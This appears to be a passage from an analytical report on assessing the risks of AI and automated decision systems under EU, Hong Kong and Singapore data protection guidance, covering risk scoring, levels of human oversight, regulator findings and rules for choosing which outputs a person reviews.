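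Risk is usually calculated as likelihood multiplied by severity, a formula the EDPB also gives. The draft does not supply a completed matrix. Organisations choose their own scale, often with two to five levels, and must explain what the levels mean, how they prioritise risks and which risks they will accept. The Catalan authority's model uses four levels. An even number is useful in practice because an undecided assessor has no middle level to choose.

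### An illustrative score for the three examples

The scale and scores are illustrative and do not come from any regulator. Probability means how often an output of this kind causes harm, from 1 (hardly ever) to 4 (most of the time). Severity, which includes how long the harm lasts, runs from 1 (a nuisance) through 2 (a small, temporary loss) and 3 (a serious setback lasting weeks or months) to 4 (a severe loss with effects lasting a year or more). The score is probability multiplied by severity, before anyone reviews the output. Scores up to 3 are low, 4 to 6 medium, and 8 or more high.

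| Use (illustration) | Foreseeable harm | Probability | Severity | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a staff memo | A colleague misunderstands a sentence and has to ask | 3 | 1 | 3 | Low |
| Chatbot answering routine customer questions | A customer misses an appointment | 3 | 2 | 6 | Medium |
| Refusing a loan | An applicant loses a house purchase or pays far more for credit for years | 2 | 4 | 8 | High |
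| Translating an employee's defence in a disciplinary case | The employee loses their job over a mistranslation | 3 | 4 | 12 | High |
| Chatbot answering questions about benefit eligibility | Someone entitled to a benefit never claims it | 3 | 4 | 12 | High |

The translation tool's risk rating moves from low to high without any change to the software. The chatbot's score likewise doubles when people start using it for something new. Suppose a large landlord's chatbot at first tells tenants about repair appointments and office hours, but some tenants then start asking whether they qualify for housing benefit. A tenant who is wrongly told "no" may not apply, and could then fall behind with the rent and eventually lose the flat.

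This harm would be easy to overlook. The landlord does not award the benefit, so the tenant has no refusal to appeal against, and the benefits office never learns that the tenant might have claimed. A tenant who describes their income and receives a clear answer will probably rely on it, even if the landlord says that its chatbot only provides information and does not assess eligibility.

Scores like these look more exact than they are. If an assessor thinks a refused applicant will usually find another lender within a few weeks, severity drops to 3 and the loan's score falls to 6, which is medium. A severity of 4 is also not twice as bad as a severity of 2. The scores are useful mainly because they force the assessor to give reasons that someone else can challenge, so the record should include both the reasons and the numbers.

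### When human review lowers the risk that called for it

The PCPD describes human oversight as a key measure for reducing risk, but it also uses the level of risk to determine how much oversight a system needs, which can become circular. Suppose the lender has an officer examine every proposed refusal and assumes that this reduces the probability of harm from 2 to 1. The loan's risk score falls from 8 to 4, which is medium. The lender concludes that a medium-risk system does not need these reviews and ends them. The probability then returns to 2, and the system is high-risk again.

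The PCPD's wording leaves some room for this mistake. Its general test for high risk is based only on the likely impact on individuals, but the PCPD describes high-risk systems for assessing job applicants as those whose risks the organisation "cannot" adequately mitigate. An employer could argue that because its recruiters' checks adequately mitigate the risks, its system is not high-risk and needs less checking.

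Organisations should record inherent risk, the risk before protective measures, separately from residual risk, the risk that remains after them. Inherent risk should determine whether the system needs human review, and residual risk should determine whether the organisation can use the system at all. If residual risk determined the need for review, an organisation could drop human review because the risk was low, even when the review was keeping it low.

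The EDPB's draft template has separate tables for inherent and residual risk. This does not fully solve the problem, because the draft defines inherent risk differently, as the risk of the planned processing with the measures the organisation intended from the start. Only measures the organisation adds later count towards residual risk. If the lender originally planned to have officers examine refusals, the "inherent" score in its template could already be 4.

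This definition makes sense because nobody plans to run a credit system without passwords or trained staff, and an assessment of such a system would be artificial and probably alarming. But for decisions about human review, the lender can assess the system with every planned measure except the review. It would then record a score of 8 without the officers and 4 with them. Anyone who later proposed ending the reviews would see that the lower score depended on them.

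The lender also needs evidence that the officers halve the risk. The EDPB's draft classes measures as planned, partially implemented or implemented. A measure counts as implemented only if it operates in practice and there is evidence that it works as intended. Telling officers to "check the score" would not be enough. Until the lender has that evidence, the cautious choice is to leave the probability at 2.

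Even good reviews mostly reduce the probability of harm, not its severity. If the lender wrongly refuses an applicant despite a review, the applicant still loses the house. The EDPB notes that a risk may be unacceptable if the potential harm is very severe, even when it is unlikely. An organisation could therefore always keep a use with a severity of 4 in the high category, whatever the score. This would prevent the circular reasoning, but almost any output could conceivably ruin someone's life, so the rule is only workable for harms that the organisation can reasonably foresee.

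Organisations should still take human review into account when they assess residual risk, because otherwise they could rarely justify a high-risk use. The PCPD considers residual risk acceptable once the organisation has reduced it as far as reasonably practicable and the potential benefits significantly outweigh it. It also recommends telling users of the system, or the people it affects, about the risks that remain.

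### When an average hides severe harm

An organisation can also understate a serious risk to a few people by averaging severity across all outputs. Suppose the landlord's chatbot gives 1,000 replies a week, of which 980 concern routine matters with a severity of 2 and 20 concern benefits with a severity of 4. The average severity is 2.04. Multiplied by a probability of 3, this gives a score of about 6, so the chatbot remains medium-risk, even though the score for the tenants who asked about benefits is 12.

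Averaging across different kinds of harm causes a similar problem, because a system that does very well on data security and badly on discrimination might get an unremarkable overall score. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a May 2026 note that Mantelero prepared for the European Commission's research ethics team. Under the note's method, applicants for EU research funding instead rate the effect on each fundamental right separately as low, medium, high or very high, and do not combine the ratings into a number. The note is advice to researchers and explicitly not official EU guidance, but a lender could easily use the same method.

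The note also criticises how organisations carry out DPIAs. It argues that they pay limited attention to rights other than data protection, and that explaining a decision in data protection terms obscures how they assessed its effect on those rights. For instance, a lender might write ten pages about how long it keeps applicants' data and one paragraph about whether its model disadvantages older women.

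Rating each right separately does not necessarily protect a small group, because the note's ratings depend partly on how many people the harm could reach, along with its likelihood, its seriousness and how hard it would be to put right. It makes sense to raise a rating when a harm could affect a million people. But the harm to one tenant is no smaller when only 19 others are in the same position, so a small number of people is a poor reason to lower a rating.

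The landlord should therefore rate the benefit questions separately from the routine ones, and treat them as high-risk whatever the average. If the high rating applies only to the replies that create the risk, the landlord has 20 replies to worry about rather than 1,000. Applying it to the whole system would put every system in the top category, because an organisation that divides people into small enough groups will always find one that faces a severe risk.

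### Consultation and reassessment

The organisation can only rate a group separately if it knows the group exists. The landlord's staff might not realise that tenants with irregular working hours often misunderstand questions about monthly income, but a benefits adviser or the tenants themselves could tell them. The PCPD says organisations may need to consult people of different genders, races and social, cultural and religious backgrounds, or experts with relevant knowledge, to identify bias and other harms.

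In the EU, Article 35(9) of the GDPR requires an organisation to seek the views of affected people or their representatives "where appropriate". This qualifier makes it easy for organisations to avoid consultation. In its draft, the EDPB would make that slightly harder by asking them to explain why consultation was inappropriate or impossible. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, goes further in its recommendations on fundamental rights assessments under the AI Act, calling for meaningful engagement throughout the process and attention to collective harms. Consultation can still miss the people who suffer most from an error, because they may be the hardest to find. For example, a tenant who never claimed a benefit does not know that they lost anything. In that case, asking an advice charity is probably more productive than sending all tenants a questionnaire.

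An assessment also becomes outdated. The GDPR requires a review at least when the risk changes, and the PCPD recommends a new assessment after significant updates to the system. The EDPB's draft template also covers changes in the processing and in its organisational or social context, so the landlord may need to review its assessment even if its chatbot has not changed.

A landlord that reassesses its chatbot's risk only when the supplier releases a new version would miss a change in what tenants ask about. It could instead check tenants' questions every month, and reassess as soon as they raise a new subject that could affect their income or home. Until the landlord has reassessed the risk, the chatbot could refer questions about benefits to an adviser.

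### What regulators find in practice

Organisations assess their own risks and have an interest in rating them low. FC Barcelona introduced face and voice recognition to update its membership records. The club rated 14 of 17 categories of risk as low and the other three as negligible, according to PPC Land's *Spain fines FC Barcelona €500,000 for failing biometric data protection assessment*. The Spanish data protection authority nevertheless concluded that the club had not carried out an adequate data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before using the technology, as datenschutz notizen reports in *Spanish AEDP v FC Barcelona*.

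The same authority fined the airport operator Aena about €10 million and ordered it to suspend biometric boarding. Biometric Update's *Spanish airport operator Aena fined $11M over biometric boarding program* reports that the authority considered Aena's DPIA incomplete and not detailed enough. Aena appealed, arguing that the penalty was disproportionate and that its system was safe from data leaks. Security is only one of the factors in an assessment.

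In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), the lead EU authority for many large technology companies, reports on its supervision of AI between 2021 and 2025. This supervision is voluntary and separate from the DPC's formal inquiries. It aims to identify significant risks and harms before a product reaches the European market. According to Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, the DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services and examined thousands of pages of documents, including risk assessments.

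The *DPC AI Insights Report*, the DPC's own summary, says most of these engagements ended with recommendations. It says companies significantly improved their compliance on legal basis, transparency, data minimisation and the protection of children, and that the DPC is prepared to intervene urgently if a company has not dealt with the risks satisfactorily. Woollacott reports that 72% of the supervision function's decisions involved transparency. Companies sometimes said little for reasons they considered legitimate, for example because fraudsters could evade a detection system if they knew how it worked.

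These figures suggest that a company's first assessment often needs some correction. They don't show that companies usually underestimate the severity of harm, since a company can receive a recommendation to explain a product more clearly even if it scored the risk correctly. The findings also come mainly from multinational technology companies, which have more lawyers than a typical landlord or small lender.

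The products the DPC examined included a customer chatbot from the online marketplace Etsy. In early discussions with Etsy, the DPC raised concerns about transparency and how long the company kept data from the chatbot, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*. Etsy added a link to its Help Centre and stated the retention periods in its privacy policy. Reading the chatbot's replies one by one would probably not have revealed either problem.

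## How Singapore and Hong Kong match human control to risk

Once an organisation has estimated the risk, it has to decide how much control people should have over the system. The data protection authorities in Singapore and Hong Kong both offer a scale with three levels: a person makes each decision, a person supervises the system, or the system acts alone. Both scales are non-binding guidance.

### Singapore's matrix

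Singapore's scale for matching human control to risk comes from its Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC). The PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), now in its second edition, is for organisations that deploy AI at scale. It excludes those that only update office software that now includes AI, so a company that translates memos with a new feature in its word processor would not be covered.

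The PDPC asks an organisation to begin with its commercial objective, such as cutting costs or making decisions more consistent, and weigh it against the risks. The organisation then chooses one of three levels of human involvement.

With a human-in-the-loop, the AI system only makes recommendations, and a person must act before any of them takes effect. The PDPC's example is a doctor who uses AI to identify possible diagnoses of an unfamiliar condition but makes the final diagnosis. The system has to give the doctor enough information to make that diagnosis, such as the factors it used and their weights.

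With human-over-the-loop, a person monitors the system and can adjust its settings while it runs or take control if something unexpected happens. The PDPC compares this to a driver who changes a satellite navigation route because of congestion. The comparison is a little confusing because the driver also picks the route at the start, and so both makes and supervises the decision.

With a human-out-of-the-loop, the system has full control and nobody can override it. Online product recommendations are one of the PDPC's examples.

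To help organisations choose a level of human control, the PDPC provides a matrix that rates the probability and severity of harm as high or low. It assigns a level only in one worked example, an online shop that wants to recommend food products automatically. A bad recommendation does little harm because customers decide for themselves what to buy, so the PDPC arrives at human-out-of-the-loop whether the probability of harm is high or low. It does not assign a level when severity is high. A human-in-the-loop seems the obvious choice when severe harm is also probable, but it is less obvious when the harm is improbable, as with a wrongly refused loan.

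The second edition mentions other factors that organisations can consider, including whether the harm is physical or intangible, whether it is reversible and whether the person can obtain recourse. An applicant who loses a house to another buyer because of a refusal cannot get it back by winning a complaint six months later, which is a good reason to have someone check the refusal before it is issued.

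The level of human control also depends on whether a person can feasibly or meaningfully take part, which can reduce that control even when the possible harm is severe. The PDPC considers a human-in-the-loop unfeasible in high-speed financial trading and impractical in driverless vehicles. For safety-critical systems, it advises organisations to let a person take control, or to make sure the system can shut down safely where human control is impossible.

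Grab, a Singapore-based ride-hailing company, chose a human-out-of-the-loop approach for allocating trips, partly because human review was not feasible. It makes more than 5,000 allocations a minute. If a person spent ten seconds on each, Grab would need over 800 people working at any moment. Grab also reasoned that a poor allocation often causes little or no harm to life, and it continuously reviews the model's performance.

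Harm to life is a narrow test for a system that distributes work, as the Uber and Ola case illustrates. If Grab had counted loss of drivers' income as a possible harm, it might have rated the severity higher. A person still could not approve 5,000 trips a minute, but could review a driver's allocations over a month if the driver complained.

An organisation can also use different levels of human control for the same product. Suade Labs, which sells regulatory compliance software to financial institutions, chose a human-in-the-loop for interpreting the results, because this requires expert knowledge and mistakes would be expensive. It chose a human-over-the-loop for tuning the model, because customers differ on whether they would rather have false alarms or miss a few cases. According to Computer Weekly, DBS Bank considered the matrix for its anti-money-laundering model and also chose a human-over-the-loop.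 Singapore has had a separate framework for AI agents since January 2026, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

### Hong Kong's three levels

Hong Kong's version first appeared in the PCPD's *Guidance on the Ethical Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. The PCPD based that guidance on several international documents, including Singapore's framework. It revised the levels in its 2024 guide, where paragraphs 30 to 33 explain how to use a risk assessment to choose a level of human control.

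Under paragraph 30, protective measures should be proportionate to the risks, and the residual risk must be acceptable in any case. Under paragraph 31, the risk assessment indicates how much human oversight the system needs, and people are ultimately accountable for the system's decisions and output. This applies to automated systems too, so a company can't blame the software for a mistranslation that nobody was supposed to check.

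Paragraph 32 contains the levels themselves:

- A high-risk system "should" have a human-in-the-loop. People keep control of the decision-making process to prevent or mitigate errors.
- A system with minimal or low risks "may" have a human-out-of-the-loop. It adopts outputs or makes decisions without human intervention.
- If neither approach is suitable, the organisation "may consider" a human-in-command. People use the system's output, oversee its operation and intervene whenever necessary.

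The PCPD therefore recommends human control for high-risk systems. It permits automation for low-risk ones but does not recommend it, so a company may still check every translation.

In paragraph 33, the PCPD advises organisations to find out whether and how human reviewers took part in training and developing the model, and notes that organisations may need the supplier to explain the model's output. A loan officer, for example, can do little with a score of 540 if the supplier will not say what lowered it. Elsewhere in the guide, the PCPD accepts that an organisation may prefer a more explainable system to a more accurate one if a reviewer has to explain to customers why they were refused a service. The lender should therefore decide on the level of human control before choosing a model.

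The three levels cover only uses that the organisation allows. The PCPD also tells organisations to identify uses that are too risky to permit. In 2021 it suggested doing this with a traffic-light system, in which red uses are forbidden, amber uses need a stringent risk assessment first, and green uses can go ahead without one.

Hong Kong's guidance is clearer than Singapore's on loans. The PCPD lists credit assessment among the uses of AI that may carry higher risk, though it does not provide a matrix.

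The PCPD took most of paragraph 32 from the 2021 guidance. The earlier text was about decisions, while the 2024 text also covers "output", which makes it easier to apply to a chatbot's replies. The PCPD also added AI-assisted medical imaging and therapies to the list of higher-risk uses. In 2021 the purpose of a human-in-the-loop was to prevent "any errors", which is impossible for a reviewer to do, and the 2024 wording also allows for mitigating them.

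### The three examples on both scales

Neither authority has assigned a level to the staff memo or the customer chatbot. The placements below are illustrations based on the probability and severity scores in the earlier risk table, with 1 and 2 counted as low and 3 and 4 as high.

| Use (illustration) | Singapore | Hong Kong | Who does what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a staff memo | Low severity, high probability: human-out-of-the-loop | Low risk: human-out-of-the-loop | The system delivers the translation. Colleagues report mistakes, and someone tests the tool occasionally. |
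| Chatbot answering routine customer questions | Low severity, high probability: human-over-the-loop | Medium risk: human-in-command | The chatbot replies. A supervisor monitors the conversations, corrects wrong answers and takes over when necessary. |
| Refusing a loan | High severity, low probability: human-in-the-loop | High risk: human-in-the-loop | The system recommends a refusal. An officer examines the application and decides, and no refusal goes out before then. |

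Singapore's matrix puts the chatbot in the low-severity row, along with the food recommendations. The PDPC chose a human-out-of-the-loop approach for the recommendations because shoppers still decide whether to buy. A customer who gets the wrong time for an appointment has no such chance to reconsider, so some supervision seems sensible. Because the matrix has only two levels of severity, it treats a missed appointment the same as a clumsy sentence in a memo.

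The guidance is less clear about how closely the chatbot's supervisor has to read its replies. In the 2024 guide, people at Hong Kong's middle level oversee "the operation of the AI system". In its 2026 report on compliance checks, the PCPD describes this level as one where people "reviewed the outputs" and intervened only if necessary. If this meant reading all 1,000 replies a week before customers saw them, the chatbot would save very little work, and the middle level would hardly differ from human-in-the-loop. More plausibly, the supervisor watches the replies as they go out and looks closely at those that seem wrong.

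The supervisor also has to be able to act in time. Someone who reads Monday's conversations on Friday can correct the chatbot's information about appointments, but cannot help the customer who missed one on Wednesday.

### When a human-in-the-loop is too expensive

The PCPD allows organisations to consider the middle level if a human-in-the-loop "is not cost-effective or practicable". It does not limit this option to medium-risk systems. A lender could therefore accept that its credit model is high-risk, decide that loan officers cost too much, and have one manager supervise automatic refusals instead.

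In the 2021 guidance's example, the middle level might be suitable if the risks were not negligible *and* a human-in-the-loop was not cost-effective or practicable. In 2024 the PCPD changed "and" to "or". This matters mainly for medium-risk systems, which can now move to the middle level even if a human-in-the-loop would be cost-effective and practicable. It makes little difference to the lender, because a high-risk system with expensive reviewers already met both conditions in 2021.

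The PCPD does not define "cost-effective". Almost any human review is expensive compared with full automation, and organisations often buy these systems to save labour. The lender in the earlier example wrongly refuses about 50 of its 50,000 applicants a year. If it refuses 15,000 applications in total and an officer spends 20 minutes reviewing each refusal, the reviews take 5,000 hours, or roughly three full-time jobs. If the officers catch half of the wrong refusals, each correction takes 200 hours of work. The lender decides whether this is cost-effective, and it might well call it poor value because it gains only the profit on one more loan from each correction. The applicant would probably disagree, because the correction lets them buy the house.

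The best answer to this worry is that the lender must still reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable, and the benefits to stakeholders must significantly outweigh the residual risk. The condition about benefits became stricter in 2024. The 2021 guidance also expected the residual risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, but it only had to be proportionate to the benefits. A lender that gives up its human-in-the-loop therefore needs other measures to compensate. It could automate only clear approvals and keep its officers for refusals, or have them examine only refusals close to the cut-off. The second option would miss an applicant whose score is very low because of a mix-up with someone else.

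The PCPD also stated in its 2021 guidance that human intervention should always be an option where the use of AI is high-risk. Its 2024 guide still refers organisations to the 2021 principles. Supervision with real power to intervene would satisfy this principle, but a manager who sees only monthly totals would find it hard to intervene in anyone's case.

These conditions reduce the problem but don't remove it. Cost can still affect what counts as "reasonably practicable", and the lender, which assesses the risk itself, might count cheaper loans for its other customers among the benefits.

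It would help to treat "not practicable" and "not cost-effective" separately. A bank that has to stop a suspicious card payment within a second cannot ask an employee first, however much it spends. It therefore has a good reason to use the middle level, provided that someone can quickly release a payment stopped by mistake. A loan application can usually wait a day, so the cost of review is a reason to make reviews more efficient or to automate fewer decisions. The PDPC also suggests that an organisation consider a solution without AI if using AI ethically costs more than the expected benefits. Much the same reasoning applies to a lender that can only make a profit by leaving severe errors uncorrected.

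### The government's four tiers

Hong Kong has another risk scale, which comes from a different public body. The government's Digital Policy Office released a guideline on generative AI on 15 April 2025. The current version, the Digital Policy Office's *Hong Kong Generative Artificial Intelligence Technical and Application Guideline* (2025), dates from December of that year. Its drafters, at the Hong Kong Generative AI Research and Development Center, divide systems into four tiers:

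| Tier | Examples | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Uses that harm people, subliminal manipulation | Prohibition and legal liability |
| High risk | Healthcare diagnostics, autonomous vehicles | Conformity assessments, human-in-the-loop, real-time monitoring |
| Limited risk | Recruitment tools, educational AI | Transparency, a way for users to opt out, annual compliance audits |
| Low risk | Spam filters, creative tools | Self-certification |

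The Digital Policy Office calls this a proposed framework, so "prohibition" is a recommendation, not a new offence. The Digital Policy Office (2026) presented the same tiers again in May.

The two scales are easy to confuse because both come from Hong Kong and both use the term human-in-the-loop. *The Decision Hong Kong Enterprise Leaders Now Face on AI and PDPO* (2026), an article by the technology vendor UD, describes the government's guideline in a section on "the PCPD's Four-Tier AI Risk Classification", although the PCPD has no such classification.

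The mistake could affect job applicants. The government's guideline classes recruitment tools as limited-risk, and the measures for that tier do not include a human-in-the-loop. But the PCPD lists the assessment of job applicants among the uses that may carry higher risk. An employer who took the four tiers for the privacy regulator's advice might conclude that the PCPD considered a notice, an opt-out and an annual audit sufficient. Neither document is binding, and an employer can easily follow both by having a recruiter decide on each application and letting applicants opt out of the AI assessment. If the two conflict, the PCPD's advice is the safer guide, because recruitment involves personal data and the PCPD supervises the law on it.

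The examples for the four tiers do not include credit assessment, customer chatbots or translation. A loan refusal is hard to place because the high-risk tier concerns critical infrastructure and the limited-risk tier concerns "moderate societal impact", which is little help in judging the effect on one applicant.

The Digital Policy Office also has categories of human oversight that are separate from the four tiers. In "collaborative" models, used for less important decisions, human judgement complements the AI, while in "human-dominated" models people make the decisions and AI only assists them. Neither category covers full automation, and the guideline does not explain how the categories relate to the tiers, so the PCPD's three levels are more useful for planning human review.

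### What organisations in Hong Kong report

The PCPD has asked organisations which level of human oversight they use, and published its latest results on 19 May in *The Privacy Commissioner’s Office has Completed Compliance Checks on 60 Organisations* (2026). Of the 60 organisations, 57 used AI in their daily operations, and 24 of these collected or used personal data through it. Of those 24, 19 (79%) had a human-in-the-loop, five (21%) had a human-in-command, and none reported a human-out-of-the-loop.

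These percentages are easy to overstate. Human Resources Online (2026) headlined its article *Nearly 80% of Hong Kong organisations adopt "human-in-the-loop" approach*, although the first paragraph correctly limits the figure to organisations that process personal data through AI. The 19 organisations are under a third of the 60. Half of the 60 had more than 500 employees, so the group does not closely resemble Hong Kong's businesses as a whole. Even if the 24 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be between about 60% and 91%.

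The PCPD also reports that every organisation that consulted its 2024 guide had a human-in-the-loop, an increase of around 17 percentage points. In the previous round, ten organisations did, or about 83% (PCPD, 2025). That implies a group of 12, in which 17 percentage points is two organisations. The 2025 report gives no figure for all 24 organisations that used personal data through AI that year, so it is impossible to tell whether human control has become more common overall. Careful organisations may also be more likely to read the guide.

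The Privacy Commissioner, Ada Chung Lai-ling, said in the PCPD's media statement that the results "demonstrated prudence". They suggest that these organisations know the PCPD's terms and that few want to tell a regulator that no one controls their AI. They are weaker evidence that the organisations match human control to risk, because the PCPD gives only one level of control for each organisation, and about half of those that used AI had three or more systems. The systems that handled personal data included chatbots, document scanners, text generators and data analysis tools. A human-in-command may be the right level for a scanner, so a company that has a human-in-the-loop for every system may be wasting its reviewers' time on scanned forms.

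An organisation's own description also reveals little about what its reviewers do. Uber said that employees had examined its fraud cases, but this did not persuade the Amsterdam court. The PCPD found no breach of Hong Kong's privacy ordinance in its checks, but the ordinance does not require any of the three levels. To learn whether organisations follow the scale, the PCPD would have to ask how risky each system is, who reviews its outputs, how long they spend on each output and how often they change one.

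## Selecting individual outputs for human review

After an organisation chooses a level of human control, someone must decide which cases a person will review. With a human-in-the-loop, a person reviews every case. A supervisor who only monitors a system needs a way to select cases, because an error in a case that nobody reviews will usually go uncorrected.

There are five main selection rules, and an organisation can combine them. The last column of the table covers EU and UK law on solely automated decisions, and its entries apply where the review is meaningful.

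| Rule | What triggers review | What it misses | Which duties it can satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | The system produces an output about someone | Errors the reviewer doesn't notice, often because there are too many cases | If the review comes before the outcome, no decision is solely automated |
| Every adverse outcome | A refusal, a lower limit or another result that goes against the person | Wrongful approvals | Refusals are no longer solely automated, but approvals still are |
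| Low-confidence cases | The system's estimate that it is right falls below a cut-off | Errors the system makes confidently | Only the cases it refers are no longer solely automated |
| Contested cases | The person asks for a review | People who don't know about the decision or don't complain | Meets the duty to provide human intervention on request, but the original decision stays solely automated |
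| Random sample | Chance | Most individual errors, if the sample is small | No duty to any particular person, but it provides evidence for the DPIA |

A lender that automates significant decisions must review contested cases, whatever other rule it uses to select cases for review. It can't replace those reviews with a random sample, because a lender that checks 2% of its refusals has still made the other 98% automatically.

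A random sample is still the best way to estimate how often the system is wrong, because the other partial rules pick unusual cases on purpose. If reviewers change 30% of contested refusals, this does not mean that 30% of all refusals are wrong, because applicants with a strong case or free time are probably more likely to complain.

### Why reviewing only refusals is not enough

Reviewing only adverse outcomes misses people who were wrongly approved, though it seems fair because it focuses on those the system turned down. Suppose a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applications and refuses the other 300. It refuses 20 people who could have repaid and approves 35 who can't afford the loan. If its officers review every refusal perfectly, they find all of the 20 and none of the 35.

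A borrower whose loan was wrongly approved is unlikely to complain when the money arrives, because the harm comes months later, with missed payments, charges and a worse credit record. Similarly, someone who wrongly receives a benefit may spend the money and then have to pay it back.

The lender also gets a distorted picture of its model. Every correction turns a refusal into an approval, so the lender can only find evidence that the model is too strict. A manager who lowered the cut-off in response would help some of the 20 but would probably add to the 35.

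There is still a good argument for concentrating human review on refusals. The lender eventually learns which borrowers default, but never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which studies how a system should refer cases to busy human experts, models a similar gap, in which the system learns whether it was right only after an expert has completed a review. But defaults are late evidence, and they are ambiguous because people also default when they lose their jobs.

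The lender could therefore review all refusals and a random sample of approvals. If 5% of approvals are wrong, as in this example, a sample of 60 will contain three wrongful approvals on average. It has about a 95% chance of containing at least one, which the officer would still have to recognise as wrong.

### Why confidence scores miss some errors

Many systems estimate how likely each output is to be correct. If a model gives one refusal a 97% chance of being correct and another 62%, it makes sense to give the officer the second. When researchers train a system to decide which cases to pass to a person, they call this approach "learning to defer".

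*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a cut-off for referring cases to a human reviewer by comparing two costs. If the system acts alone, the expected cost is its chance of being wrong multiplied by the cost of an error. If it refers the case, the cost is the reviewer's time. The system should therefore refer a case when its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of review ÷ cost of an error). If an error costs four times as much as a review, the cut-off is 75%.

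Selecting outputs for review based on a system's own confidence works only if the system judges its accuracy correctly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on records of human decisions, including decisions on 20,000 loan applications. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition (66%).

The models also differed greatly in how readily they referred cases. GPT-5-mini referred about half of its cases when its accuracy was 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, still referred about half at 91%. A lender that replaced one with the other could greatly change its officers' workload, even if it kept the same instructions.

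When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer was four times as bad as a referral and let it reason for longer, the share of cases in which it chose correctly between acting and referring rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. They also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to weigh wrong answers against referrals explicitly. It chose correctly almost every time when it was given an estimate of its accuracy, but in only about 84% of cases when it had to guess its accuracy.

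Newer models may do better, but a stronger model would not remove a limitation of the loan test. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the lender's past decision, even if that decision was an unfair refusal.

The most worrying errors are those a system makes with high confidence, because a rule that refers only doubtful cases to an officer would miss them. For example, a lender's software that merges the files of two applicants with the same name may refuse an application with near certainty because the merged file clearly shows debts.

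*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) counted legal reasoning errors in which the system had rated its own confidence at nine or more out of ten. These made up 31.7% of all cases for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT with GPT-5.2. A law firm that reviewed only answers rated below nine would have missed all of these errors. A credit model tested against years of repayments should be better calibrated than a chatbot rating itself, but the lender has to check that it is.

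Checking requires cases with known answers, and having more of them can reduce both the share of cases referred and the risk. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines an AI judge that keeps its verdict when its confidence is above a cut-off and otherwise passes the case on. When the number of cases used to set the cut-off rose from 96 to 384, the median share passed on fell from 32% to 13%, and the measured risk fell from 5.2% to 2.9%. A lender could get cases with known answers from its random sample, as long as the sample includes decisions where the model's confidence was high.

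Referral by confidence also changes the mix of cases that reviewers see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three referral methods on chest X-rays, with images of a collapsed lung making up 3.21% of the training data. When the system referred about 10% of all images, it referred 38% to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung, depending on the method. This might seem desirable, since doctors should look at dangerous cases.

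The same researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 galaxy images each into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Participants who saw mostly one type were less accurate on that type than those who saw a balanced mix. The researchers tentatively suggest that people expect some variety and begin to doubt correct answers after a long run of the same one.

Sorting galaxies is very different from reading loan files, so the size of the effect may not be the same. But a loan officer who receives 30 justified refusals in a row might well start to wonder whether one of them should be an approval. Adding some ordinary cases to the queue could help, and would also provide the random sample.

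### An illustrative formula

The following rule is an illustration that no regulator prescribes. An organisation reviews an output when:

p × H × d > c

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, H is the harm if it is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer corrects the error, and c is the cost of the review.

Suppose a loan refusal has a 4% chance of being wrong, and a wrong refusal costs the applicant £2,000 because they have to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. The officer corrects half of the errors, and each review costs £15. The expected benefit of a review is 4% × £2,000 × 50% = £40, which is more than £15, so the review is worthwhile.

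Now suppose the officer sees only the score and a short summary, and corrects just one error in ten. The expected benefit falls to £8, which is less than £15. Applying the formula literally would mean ending the reviews.

That conclusion would be wrong. Without review, the expected harm is £80 per refusal in both cases. The good review reduces it to £40 and the poor one to £72. Ending the poor reviews would save the lender £15 but make the decision slightly more dangerous, raising the applicant's expected loss from £72 to £80.

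The lender should instead improve the review or the system. Officers who can see payslips and telephone applicants might correct 60% of errors. The expected benefit would then be £48, which is more than the cost of review even if that doubled to £30. A better model might help more. Reducing the chance of error from 4% to 1% would cut the expected harm from £80 to £20, even without review. If the lender can do neither, it has a good reason to stop using the model for refusals.

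The cut-off in *Act or Escalate?* is a version of the same formula that assumes a referral costs only the reviewer's time and the reviewer is always right, so d is 100%. With the loan figures, the lender would refer every refusal the model was less than 99.25% sure of. The cut-off falls as reviewers get worse, to 98.5% if d is 50% and 92.5% if d is 10%, so the lender would leave more refusals to the system.

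A second opinion can also reduce accuracy. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) examines systems that judge whether a text is positive or negative about a particular person or organisation. The study selected the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence and used a second model, not a person, to reconsider them. Averaging the two models' probabilities improved most of the results but reduced accuracy on one collection of texts. When an organisation estimates d, it should therefore subtract the number of correct outputs that its reviewers make incorrect from the number of errors they fix.

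### Why cost cannot decide who has a right to review

The formula has the same weakness as Hong Kong's exception for cases where human control is not cost-effective, because the lender makes the estimates and pays the £15, but the applicant bears the £2,000.

The formula also gives awkward results when errors are rare. The lender in the earlier example wrongly refuses 50 people out of 15,000, so p is about 0.33%. With the same harm, cost and 50% chance of correction, the expected benefit is £3.33 per review. The formula would leave all 50 people without a review, although each loses £2,000.

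People with less money at stake are even less likely to be selected for review. Suppose losing a cheap phone contract costs someone £200. With a 4% chance of an error and a 50% chance that a reviewer would correct it, the expected benefit of review is £4, compared with a cost of £15. But £200 may be a very poor estimate of the harm to someone who needs the phone to find work, and the harm of discrimination is even harder to value in money.

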